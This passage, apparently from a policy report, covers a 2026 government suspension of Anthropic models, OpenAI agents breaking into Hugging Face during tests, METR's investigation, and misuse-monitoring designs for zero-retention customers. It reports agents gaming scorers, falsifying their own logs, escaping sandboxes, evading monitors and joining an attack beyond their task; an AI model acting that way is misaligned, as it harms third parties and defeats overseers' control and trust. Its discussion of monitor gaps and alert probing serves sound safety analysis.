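Anthropic's own accounts do not separate out the cost of the suspension either. Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the company cited the suspension in its share prospectus and warned that similar government actions could recur. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports revenue of $16.8 billion for July to September, up 45% in three months. He considers this growth disappointing and suggests several causes, including Fable's retention rule and competition from OpenAI. The suspension fell almost entirely in the previous quarter, and any customers it drove away would be hard to distinguish from those who left for other reasons.

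Foreign governments learned that a US decision could remove a service they had just obtained. The European Union had gained access to Mythos that month after weeks of negotiation. The European Commission said the suspension reinforced Europe's need for technological sovereignty, meaning less dependence on foreign suppliers.

India is the second-largest market for Anthropic's consumer service and accounted for about 6% of global use in Anthropic's March figures. Indian users use Claude for programming more than for almost any other task. Abhishek Upperwal, founder of the Indian company Soket AI, called for India to invest heavily in AI research and build its own models, Hindustan Times reported. Ganesh Gopalan, head of the Indian company Gnani.ai, said countries could not rely solely on foreign-controlled AI and predicted that such disruptions would speed up the development of domestic models.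 Both men have a commercial interest in that shift, but the suspension was a concrete example of the risk they described.

Instead of relying on a domestic model, an Indian company could protect itself by running a foreign open-weight model on its own computers, where the developer could not switch it off remotely. The company would have to pay for the hardware, and might have to accept a weaker model and do its own safety monitoring.

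### Preparing for a sudden withdrawal

Ninety minutes is not enough time to choose and test a replacement. An insurer whose agent handles 10,000 claims a month could also send 200 of them to a second model and compare the answers. If the two models cost about the same, this would add 2% to the insurer's model bill. At five minutes per comparison, a person would need about 17 hours a month to review them. The insurer would also have to adapt its instructions for each model and repeat the work whenever either one changed.

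An older model from the same developer is the easiest fallback because the existing contract and software usually still work. It would have been enough in June, when the order covered only two of Anthropic's models, but not for the federal agencies that President Trump told in February to stop using all of Anthropic's products. A fallback model from a second developer protects against that kind of ban, but the customer must negotiate another contract and check another set of retention rules.

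The same government decision may affect two US developers. TechRadar's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'* cites a 26 June Reuters report that OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. A customer that wants a reliable fallback would do better to test a model already in general use than to wait for a competitor's newest one.

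A fallback model also needs a record of where the first one stopped. The insurer's agent could record each completed step in the insurer's own database, with a unique reference for each payment. The payment system would reject a second request with the same reference, so the replacement could not pay a policyholder twice. Without such records, employees might have to check every unfinished claim by hand.

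Building these checkpoints takes programmers' time and creates another store of private information. The insurer must protect the saved claims and delete them when it no longer needs them. It should also keep a copy of each task's history outside the model provider's systems, because losing access to the model could also mean losing access to the history stored there.

Contracts can settle who pays for an interruption, but they cannot bring a model back. Spencer Fane, a law firm, points out that 18 days fell between two problems that contracts usually cover: short technical failures, for which a supplier gives credits, and long absences, which allow a customer to leave. It recommends terms that deal specifically with government action:

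- The supplier must promptly tell customers about an order or a threatened one.
- Fees fall during a suspension, and the customer can leave if it lasts too long.
- The supplier helps customers move to another model.
- The contract states whether a stricter classifier counts as a material change to the service.

Each protection moves some of the cost to the supplier, which may ask for a higher price or refuse. A small customer on standard terms has little power to negotiate. Even a large customer would have gained little from a notice clause in June, because Anthropic says it received the letter the same evening it had to act.

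### Legal powers to order a withdrawal

Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, a notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Such letters take effect without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule. Under the June letter, letting a foreign national use either model counted as an export, even if that person was in the United States.

European and Californian lawmakers have taken different approaches:

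| | US export controls | EU AI Act | California's SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Used against Anthropic in June 2026 | Enforceable against developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| Who decides | Commerce Department | European Commission | The developer, although the attorney general could go to court |
| Grounds | National security and foreign military intelligence | Breach of the Act's duties or a serious risk from the model | Conditions in the developer's safety plan, or a breach of the bill |
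| Reach | Foreign nationals anywhere | The EU market | Every copy the developer controls |
| Main penalty | Criminal and civil penalties | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Civil penalties |

The legal basis for the US order is disputed. Commerce relied on two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown considers it unprecedented to use the second power to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide.

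Commerce also had to treat using a hosted model as an export of the model. Export law covers some transfers inside the United States. For example, showing controlled source code to a foreign engineer in Boston counts as an export to the engineer's home country. But a Fable user receives answers, not the model's weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the rules require a "release" of technology and that Commerce has previously said potential access does not count as one. Commerce also issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over a network is generally not an export if the customer receives no underlying technology.

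The government could reply that a model's answers can reveal its abilities. In distillation, for example, a rival sends a model a huge number of prompts and uses the answers to train its own model. The Harvard Law Review doubts this argument because people can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, though with difficulty, and the rules on transfers inside the country still exclude finished programs. Rozenshtein suggests that individual answers might count as controlled technology if they help someone build a cyber weapon. That theory would fit an order about dangerous answers better than one that banned every use of the model, including harmless uses such as help with a recipe.

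The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that existing law does not allow such controls. Rozenshtein still found the order's legal framework at least plausible. Legion sued, asking a federal court to decide whether Commerce had exceeded its powers.

The EU AI Act addresses AI models directly. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model, and Article 93 lets it request that a developer reduce a risk or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before making a request, the Commission may hold a structured dialogue in which the developer can offer its own solution. It can fine a developer that ignores the request. The Act also gives developers a right to be heard, so it is less suited to an order that takes effect the same evening. A withdrawal from the EU market would require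 a provider to separate users by location, which is much easier than separating them by nationality, though some users would disguise their location.

SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to build a way to shut them down fully before training began. Developers would also have had to write down when they would use it and consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World's Most Powerful* describes the bill as an attempt to create a kill switch accessible to government, but the developer would have controlled the switch. Anthropic already had the technical means to disable Fable in June, so the bill's requirement to consider disruption would have been more useful to Anthropic's customers than its requirement to build a shutdown mechanism.

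### Fast orders and statutory rules

Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block an unsafe model. Two days before the order, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for safeguards against political favouritism and mandatory testing by qualified outsiders in four areas, including cybersecurity and biological weapons, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Anthropic objected that the order did not follow a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

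The wider dispute between Anthropic and the administration made that objection more serious. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth linked the June order to the Pentagon's earlier break with the company, though the administration said the order was unrelated. The administration did not restrict OpenAI's GPT-5.5, although Anthropic had found that it could reproduce the reported results. Published criteria would have made it easier to tell whether the government was treating the two companies differently because of risk or politics.

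A dangerous jailbreak can spread online within hours, which is an argument for acting fast. Kessler told Congress that an ordinary export licence may need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, but an "is informed" letter does not. A developer loses money when it withdraws a model, so it may underestimate the danger. If Sacks is right that Anthropic refused to act, officials could not simply wait for it to change its mind.

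The June executive order had created only a voluntary review and, as the Irish Times noted, gave the government no power to block a release. In July, Kessler warned companies that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the process. That warning makes the process harder to refuse, and Spencer Fane calls the framework coercive in practice for a similar reason.

Commerce lifted the controls in return for Anthropic's commitments to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on standards for future releases. Lutnick's letter of 30 June allowed Commerce to restore the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. The letter did not define those circumstances, provide for a hearing or give Anthropic's customers a right to be warned.

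Lawmakers could keep a fast emergency power but limit its use. For example, a statute could let officials suspend a model immediately for seven days, then require them to present technical evidence to an independent judge or expert panel. The evidence could stay secret if publishing it would help attackers. Under such a law, Commerce could have acted on 12 June, but by 19 June it would have had to justify keeping Fable offline.

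## April to September 2026: unauthorized agent actions found late in the records

The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 took effect within hours because officials and Anthropic already knew about the jailbreak. But when an AI agent does something its developer never authorised, nobody can stop it until someone notices. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI did not learn that its agents were responsible until a week after the attack ended.

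Most of the agents in the 2026 incidents were taking part in tests or working inside the developer's own company, with no outside customer directing them. The cases still matter for deployed models because the conditions favoured the developer. It ran the agents on its own systems, held the text of what they did, could stop them without interrupting a customer's business, and had no zero data retention (ZDR) agreement to respect. A developer would usually see less of what a customer's agent does, whose tools may run on the customer's machines.

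A customer's agent would be easier to control in one respect, because it would have product safeguards that OpenAI had turned off to measure the models' full hacking ability.

The table compares five cases. The dates for the two July cases come mainly from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August.

| Action in 2026 | Discovery | Containment | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| From April: Claude models breach three organisations during Anthropic's tests | By 30 July | — | 30 July |
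| 18 June: an AI agent acts without permission on an Australian Medicare portal | August | — | To the government on 10 September |
| 11 to 13 July: OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face by 13 July; OpenAI on 20 July | Hugging Face cuts off access on 13 July; OpenAI shuts down the last known copy of the models on 29 July | Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI on 21 July |
| 19 July: agents take over part of OpenAI's research systems | Same day | OpenAI starts stopping the tests five and a half hours after the alert | 5 August |
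| September: an OpenAI research model gains limited internet access | 20 September | Pause begins the same day | By 25 September |

Hugging Face noticed the July intrusion first and had shut the agents out a week before OpenAI understood its own role. In the Medicare case, the developer learned of the action at least 44 days after it happened, and the Australian government heard at least ten days after that. A log kept for the ordinary 30 days would have expired on 18 July, before the developer learned of the action. Anthropic disclosed its earliest cases at least three months after they happened, but it may have discovered them before then, so the detection delay may have been shorter.

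### Warnings before the intrusion

OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents before they reached Hugging Face. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet when it should not have. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue.

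Late on 4 July, heavy use by the agents made an internal software service stop working. While restoring it, responders found that someone had gained administrator control. They took the service offline, rebuilt it and blocked the routes that the agents had used. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. On 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion, the alert reached people who could have stopped the test. They may have misjudged it because a hacking test might be expected to produce suspicious network activity. They needed a rule defining which events require a stop, and a faster alarm would not have helped them. O'Brien and colleagues had advised developers to write such a rule before an incident.

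### How the two companies matched their records

Hugging Face uses language models to sort security signals from noise, and this system flagged the intrusion. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company then ran AI agents over a log of more than 17,000 events and reconstructed the attack in hours instead of days. It had first tried leading commercial models, but their guardrails, which were meant to stop attackers, blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own servers.

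*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later account of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face recovered them from logs on an outside server that the agents had used, and compared them with its own platform logs.

These records showed what the attackers had done but not who they were. Hugging Face did not know which model was responsible when it announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI had the agents' transcripts but did not know they recorded an attack on another company. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected.

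On 19 July, a security tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own research systems. The alert was about something else, but investigators following it up found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI discovered its responsibility when it learned that the credentials had already been revoked. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account, so each company had part of the evidence.

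Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37 UTC on 19 July, more than five hours after the alert at 12:03. In between, agents read 956 secrets, such as keys, from an internal store and took control of an underlying machine. OpenAI reported that it had shut down the whole family of research models by 23 July, then found a copy it had missed on its own systems and shut it down on 29 July.

### METR's reconstruction

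OpenAI agreed on 29 July to let outsiders study the agents' behaviour. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 of free model use for the analysis.

OpenAI at first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI provided a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. The researchers also received more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board. They could ask for more data and question OpenAI's staff, but they could not search OpenAI's systems directly or run the research model that had done most of the hacking.

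They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through the board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public.

Many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI's report describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. METR concluded that the agents seemed more interested in learning how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it. It also found that agents had recognised the attack as outside their task and joined anyway. Both findings depended on the text of the agents' reasoning and messages.

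The records had several weaknesses:

- **Missing activity.** METR estimated that it had slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. It could not explain why many agents stopped at the same time early on 12 July.
- **Missing times.** The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no time for each action, so the researchers had to estimate the order of events.
- **False entries.** Agents had falsified the record of some of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts. The cases METR found were small and obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones.
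- **Possible deletions.** OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. METR thought it unlikely that they had changed the board significantly.

A tamper-evident log would have helped with the last problem. If OpenAI had stored a Merkle root on a separate system before 19 July, investigators could have checked whether anyone had altered the older messages. Such a log would not have exposed the false entries in the transcripts.

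OpenAI and METR seem to disagree about the false entries. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive, but METR found falsified results in the transcripts OpenAI gave it. Both could be right if the monitors use a different record from those transcripts, though neither report is enough to determine whether they do.

The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the researchers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. The model made mistakes that took them some time to catch, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had misrepresented some of the evidence. The researchers could check only some of the model's work by hand, so the broad findings are more reliable than the individual anecdotes.

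OpenAI also set the limits of the investigation. METR did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, or whether the planned repairs would be enough. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, though METR stated that nothing important to the conclusions was removed except where the text noted it. METR acknowledged that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its editing decisions.

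A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* criticised OpenAI for imposing such terms and called for access like that of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. METR had argued for wider investigations that also trace the causes of such behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR acknowledged such an investigation could take weeks or months.

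### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI had earlier paused an internal model designed for long tasks. It brought the model back with monitoring that examines sequences of actions.

OpenAI imposed broader suspensions after the Hugging Face incident. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a pause on running frontier models with the ability to execute code in its research clusters. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

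In September, a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models. Including inference made the pause much more useful as a safety measure. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were being evaluated, so a pause on training alone would not have stopped them.

The September pause lasted 11 days. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training and internal inference resumed on 1 October, after OpenAI had fixed flaws and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. To find the flaws, OpenAI had told teams of agents to try to escape. The agents reached the live internet and communicated across barriers meant to separate them.

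OpenAI also decided to train its frontier models without live internet access. According to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*, the models are now trained on stored copies of web pages.

OpenAI set these conditions and judged whether it had met them. It announced the restart three weeks afterwards, on 23 October. The company said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out routes that would take more effort to exploit.

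The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside reviewers, METR and Redwood, found a related flaw in a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used it to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had since repaired every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the repairs.

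### Later review and live monitoring

The stored records were useful even though OpenAI read them late. Responders used them to find stolen credentials that needed replacing, and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. OpenAI then searched its records of other agents' activity, and by late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions. Those organisations could check their systems and hold OpenAI responsible for any damage. But the review came too late to stop the agents from copying four of Hugging Face's private code repositories.

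Live monitoring has to be fast to prevent such losses. On 11 July, the agents first extracted internal data from Hugging Face, and 26 minutes later Hugging Face's working credentials appeared on the agents' message board. Later that day they ran their first command on one of the company's servers, and in under 13 hours they had administrator access to several groups of machines.

Before the incident, OpenAI's monitoring did not cover every task in which a model used tools, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The new system checks the model's internal activity at every token and sends suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. Staff who are paged are expected to pause the work if they cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that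 the alarm is false. OpenAI is also building a way to end a test automatically when nobody responds.

An hour would have been too long to stop the spread of credentials on 11 July. However, the agents had been preparing for days, and OpenAI claims the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI made this claim after studying the incident, when it knew what to look for, and it gives no false alarm rate. Expecting staff to pause when in doubt may matter as much as the earlier alert, since the staff who received the June warning let the test continue.

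A monitor that runs alongside an agent may flag an action too late to stop it. In the "auto-review" mode of Codex, OpenAI's coding product, a second model checks tool calls that need elevated permissions before they run. It can block a call or ask the user to confirm it. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments on records from the Hugging Face incident, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

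Suppose the insurer's agent starts deleting 200 photographs by mistake, at one per second. A person who reads the log a week later can list all 200 and restore any that have a backup. A monitor that takes 30 seconds to stop the agent saves 170. A review before each deletion could save them all, but at two seconds per review, a legitimate job of the same size would take ten minutes instead of just over three. The insurer could limit the delay by reviewing only actions that are hard to undo, such as deletions and payments.

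## August to November 2026: safety monitoring on records the customer holds

OpenAI could reconstruct the July attack on Hugging Face because it had kept its agents' transcripts. If a customer with zero data retention (ZDR) had run those agents, OpenAI would have had no transcripts. Anthropic had closed this gap for its strongest models in June by storing customers' text for 30 days, but many regulated businesses could not accept that. Within three months both companies had announced systems in which the customer can store the records while the provider's software searches them for misuse.

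### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI already checked ZDR customers' requests, but only one at a time. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), published on 19 August, previews Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for patterns across related requests. These include repeated attempts to get past safeguards, coordination between accounts, and threats disguised as routine research. OpenAI also wants the system to detect an AI agent that keeps working after its user has told it to stop.

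For the insurer's claims program, the process would run roughly as follows:

1. The program sends a request. OpenAI's existing classifiers check it, and the model answers.
2. The prompt and answer stay in storage that the insurer controls.
3. OpenAI's automated systems examine related requests together.
4. If they find a risk, the insurer receives a full alert. OpenAI receives only the alert's category and severity.
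5. OpenAI decides whether to act against the account. Its staff cannot read the text, even after a flag.
6. The insurer investigates with its own records. If it wants to appeal, it can choose to share some of them with OpenAI.

OpenAI was also developing a version in which it would store the text, encrypted with keys the customer controls. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, the system is for eligible enterprise and API customers. It changes nothing for people with consumer ChatGPT accounts, who never had zero data retention.

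The August announcement does not say how long the text must stay in storage, how often the software examines it or how many false alarms to expect. The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* also notes that OpenAI had not explained how it would handle false alarms. OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September, when it began rolling out the system. Its developer documentation now cites the paper, tells customers to configure their own storage and refers them to a setup guide for the other technical and operational requirements.

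### OpenAI's fallback options

When OpenAI withdraws ZDR from a customer for a particular model, it can handle that customer's text under either Private Retention or Safety Retention.

| Arrangement | What OpenAI may keep | Can its staff read the text? |
|---|---|---|
| ZDR with Private Safety Processing | No prompts or answers, apart from suspected child abuse images | Only what the customer shares |
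| Private Retention (formerly "Eyes Off") | Encrypted logs on infrastructure that OpenAI manages, including flagged text and a sample of requests | Only if the law requires it |
| Safety Retention | Text that its classifiers flag | Yes |

OpenAI can impose Safety Retention only to deal with severe risks, but its documentation sets no such condition for Private Retention. As written, the terms would let OpenAI apply Private Retention to a customer that had done nothing suspicious, perhaps because a new model was unusually capable. That would closely resemble Anthropic's June rule, except that OpenAI's staff could not read the text. A company that chooses OpenAI for its ZDR would need to check, each time it adopts a new model, that ZDR still applies.

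The sample can include requests that no classifier has flagged. OpenAI presumably wants some of these to look for misuse that its classifiers missed, but a hospital or law firm would have to assume that any request might end up in the logs. The documentation says the logs are encrypted but not who holds the keys, although OpenAI said in August that customers would control the keys to any text it stored.

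### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September and opened it to eligible customers as a public beta on 23 November. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) says EFS is meant to help zero-retention customers spot misuse spread across many requests. Anthropic designed it with more than 100 customers, including a group of security chiefs from the largest US banks.

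If the insurer used EFS with its own storage and keys, the steps would be:

1. The insurer sets up storage in its own cloud account, with its own encryption keys, access rules and audit log.
2. Its claims program sends a request, and Anthropic's usual classifiers check it.
3. An encrypted record goes to the insurer's storage, and Anthropic promptly deletes its temporary copies. The record may include the prompt, the answer and the model's reasoning.
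4. The record stays there for 30 days.
5. Anthropic's software scans the stored records for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs of stolen credentials.
6. If it finds something, it creates a "Safety Case", which lists the type of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the suspicious transcripts, but leaves out the prompts and answers.
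7. The insurer's security team reviews the transcripts and reports back to Anthropic.

Anthropic's Safety Case is more like a police case file than what researchers normally call a "safety case", which is a structured argument that a system is safe. Customers can collect these files from cloud storage or through an API and load them into the software that already gathers their security alerts.

Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that the cloud service runs Anthropic's software, which makes "occasional 15-minute scans" of the stored data. Pogorelec (2026) says in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that the cloud provider runs the safeguards for customers of Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud. Neither source gives the time between scans, which limits how quickly an alert can arrive.

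In September, Anthropic had said that flags "go directly to the customer" and that no review by its own employees was required. But Jon Turow, who leads safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models, told Metz that the company also gets an alert but can't access the related data. Abdullahi similarly writes in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* that Anthropic receives monitoring metadata. The two providers' systems are therefore more alike than their first announcements suggested.

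Reports of the beta do not make clear how reviewers would read the flagged conversations in step 7. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), citing Anthropic's documentation, reports that the customer's own staff cannot directly read the stored records, which are in a protected format. The reviewers might use the identifiers to find the same conversations in the company's ordinary logs, or Anthropic might provide a tool that opens only the flagged records. If the reviewers need ordinary logs, a company that keeps none would receive an alert but have nothing to review.

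EFS also omits some data. On Anthropic's own platform, it covers requests through the Messages API, the ordinary interface for sending prompts, but does not automatically cover uploaded files, the results of bulk jobs, or sessions in Claude Managed Agents, a service in which Anthropic runs the agent. The omission of agent sessions matters for step 5 because they can contain the kind of long sequence that EFS looks for. Support for Microsoft's Foundry platform will come later.

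### Zero retention in the meantime

Between the announcement and the beta, Anthropic let some customers use its Fable models with ordinary ZDR. It notified eligible organisations, and others could apply. By late November the offer covered Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, but not the Mythos models.

Anthropic limits the offer to a customer's own internal business applications, though some companies that build products on Claude may pass it on to their business customers under separate terms. Anthropic's usage policy, real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still apply. Anthropic can change or withdraw the offer, including in response to misuse.

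For almost three months, Anthropic served these customers without the 30 days of records it had called necessary in June. It may have judged the risk acceptable because it chose the customers and barred most public-facing uses, where strangers could send the prompts. Commercial pressure probably mattered too. In a report quoted by Metz, Anthropic acknowledged that the June rule would "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow it. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) had contrasted the two companies on the day of OpenAI's preview.

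### The two systems compared

The table describes both systems as of late November 2026, in the versions where the customer stores the records.

| | OpenAI: ZDR with Private Safety Processing | Anthropic: EFS |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Rollout began in September | Public beta for eligible customers since 23 November |
| Where records sit | Infrastructure the customer controls | The customer's own cloud account |
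| Who holds the keys | The customer (inferred) | The customer |
| How long records stay | Not given in the announcement | 30 days |
| What reads them | OpenAI's automated systems | Anthropic's software, which the cloud provider runs on some platforms |
| What the customer receives | A full alert | A Safety Case without prompts or answers |
| What the provider receives | Category and severity | An alert and metadata |
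| Who reviews a flag | The customer; OpenAI sees text only if the customer shares it | The customer, who reports back to Anthropic |
| Who can suspend the account | OpenAI, on the basis of the signal | Anthropic (inferred from its general terms) |

In both systems the customer can also stop its own use by revoking a key. The systems differ mainly in who is supposed to respond first. OpenAI says it will use the signal to decide on enforcement, while Anthropic presents the customer's security team as the main responder. Neither company has published a severity level at which it would suspend an account without waiting for the customer's explanation.

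### Confidential computing and remote attestation

Even when the customer controls the encryption keys, monitoring software must read the decrypted text to search it for misuse. OpenAI's instructions for its general key-management service, which is separate from Private Safety Processing, show how such arrangements usually work. The key stays in the customer's key service, and the customer must let OpenAI send requests to encrypt and decrypt data. The customer can refuse further requests at any time, and its logs can show when each request happened. After decryption, the provider's software processes the text on a computer that the customer may not control.

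Confidential computing addresses part of this problem. A processor encrypts a program's memory and keeps out other software, including the tools the machine's owner would normally use to look inside. Remote attestation lets someone elsewhere check which program is running in this protected area, called a trusted execution environment. Sun and Guzzo (2026), two TikTok employees writing in *Private AI*, describe the combination as hardware isolation plus a hardware-signed report.

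If EFS or Private Safety Processing used this method, the insurer could release its key as follows:

1. The processor loads the monitoring program and computes a hash of it.
2. The processor signs the hash with a key that its manufacturer built into the chip.
3. The insurer's key service checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the version the insurer approved.
4. If both are correct, the key service lets that environment decrypt the records.

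If an engineer at the provider adds a line of code that copies every prompt to another server, the program's hash changes and the insurer's key service does not release the key. The insurer therefore no longer has to trust that nobody made such a change.

The insurer still has to trust the approved version. A hash identifies a program without revealing what it does, so someone independent would need to read the source code and confirm that it produces that hash. *OpenPcc* (2026), which proposes an open design for serving models in protected hardware, similarly calls the security and privacy assurances of Google's Private AI Compute difficult to verify.

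A program can also leak text through the alerts it is allowed to send, though a narrow format makes this slow. If an alert contains one of 16 categories and one of four severity levels, there are 64 possible messages, so each alert carries six bits of information. A plain-text prompt of 1,000 characters takes up 8,000 bits, so a program would need more than 1,300 alerts to leak it, and the customer would notice that many. Longer alerts with free text would not have this protection.

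Other weaknesses lie outside the program. The insurer must trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from earlier versions of such hardware. Updates are also a problem, because every change to a classifier changes the hash. If the insurer insists on inspecting each version, an urgent fix for a new attack may have to wait. If it approves every version automatically, attestation proves little. Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds such systems, Private Stack, lists software updates among the challenges of these designs in *Improving Safety with Privacy*, along with appeals, incidents and whom to trust with what.

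Homomorphic encryption would avoid the need to trust hardware, because it lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. *OpenPcc* cites a system that runs a language model this way at about 0.2 tokens per second, so a 500-token answer would take about 42 minutes. Companies have chosen protected hardware for serving models because it is much faster.

OpenAI says that Private Inference, a separate product it began testing with a small group of customers on 25 November, uses confidential computing to isolate customers' data while the model runs. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* that the processing takes place in "attested confidential environments". IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步*, a Chinese news report, adds that OpenAI had not disclosed the technical design, participating customers, price or launch date.

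Neither OpenAI's August announcement of Private Safety Processing nor Anthropic's September announcement of EFS mentions confidential computing or attestation, though Tetali argues that both techniques can support safety checks. *OpenPcc* includes Anthropic among the companies that have designed protected hardware systems for running models, but this does not show that Anthropic uses such a system to scan customers' records. A customer judging by the announcements alone should treat the limits on what the scanning software does as contractual promises.

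### Stolen credentials and dishonest customers

Suppose a thief copies the insurer's API key and uses it to plan attacks on other companies' networks. Anthropic says EFS looks for signs of stolen or leaked credentials, which are difficult to detect without monitoring traffic. The insurer is well placed to judge such an alert because it knows that its claims program has no reason to scan networks, whereas a reviewer at Anthropic might mistake the requests for authorised security work. The insurer also wants to stop the thief and can revoke the key immediately.

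This arrangement is weaker on speed. If the alert arrives at 7 p.m. on Friday and the insurer's team returns at 9 a.m. on Monday, the thief has another 62 hours. The provider could suspend the key in the meantime, but neither announcement specifies how long the provider would wait. A thief who had also broken into the insurer's cloud account might be able to delete the alert before anyone read it.

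A dishonest customer is a harder problem, since the people who receive the alert are responsible for the misuse. Anthropic's September account of EFS gave no role to anyone else. Anthropic now receives an alert too, so it at least knows that something may be wrong. OpenAI's design covers this case from the start, because the company can act on the category and severity without the customer's help.

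However, neither provider can check the text. Suppose 10,000 organisations use such a system and five of them are malicious. If the software catches 80% of malicious customers and wrongly flags 0.2% of honest ones, it will produce four correct alerts and about 20 false ones. These numbers are invented, but the same problem arises whenever misuse is rare. Suspending all 24 customers would stop four attackers but also cut off 20 honest businesses. Asking for an explanation first would help only if the provider could tell true explanations from false ones, and a malicious customer could report that its reviewers had found nothing.

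Honest customers could clear themselves by sharing the flagged conversations. A provider might then treat a refusal as suspicious, but a law firm might refuse because it is forbidden to share them. Both companies reduce the problem by offering these systems only to eligible customers, so a criminal group would have to pose convincingly as a business or take over a real one to get access.

An attacker could also use the alerts to learn how to avoid detection. A Safety Case identifies the transcripts that raised suspicion, so a malicious customer could rephrase its requests and see whether the alerts stop. Anthropic could delay alerts to customers it distrusts or make them less specific, but that would make the system less useful to honest customers. Neither announcement discusses this risk.

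### Campaigns across several customers

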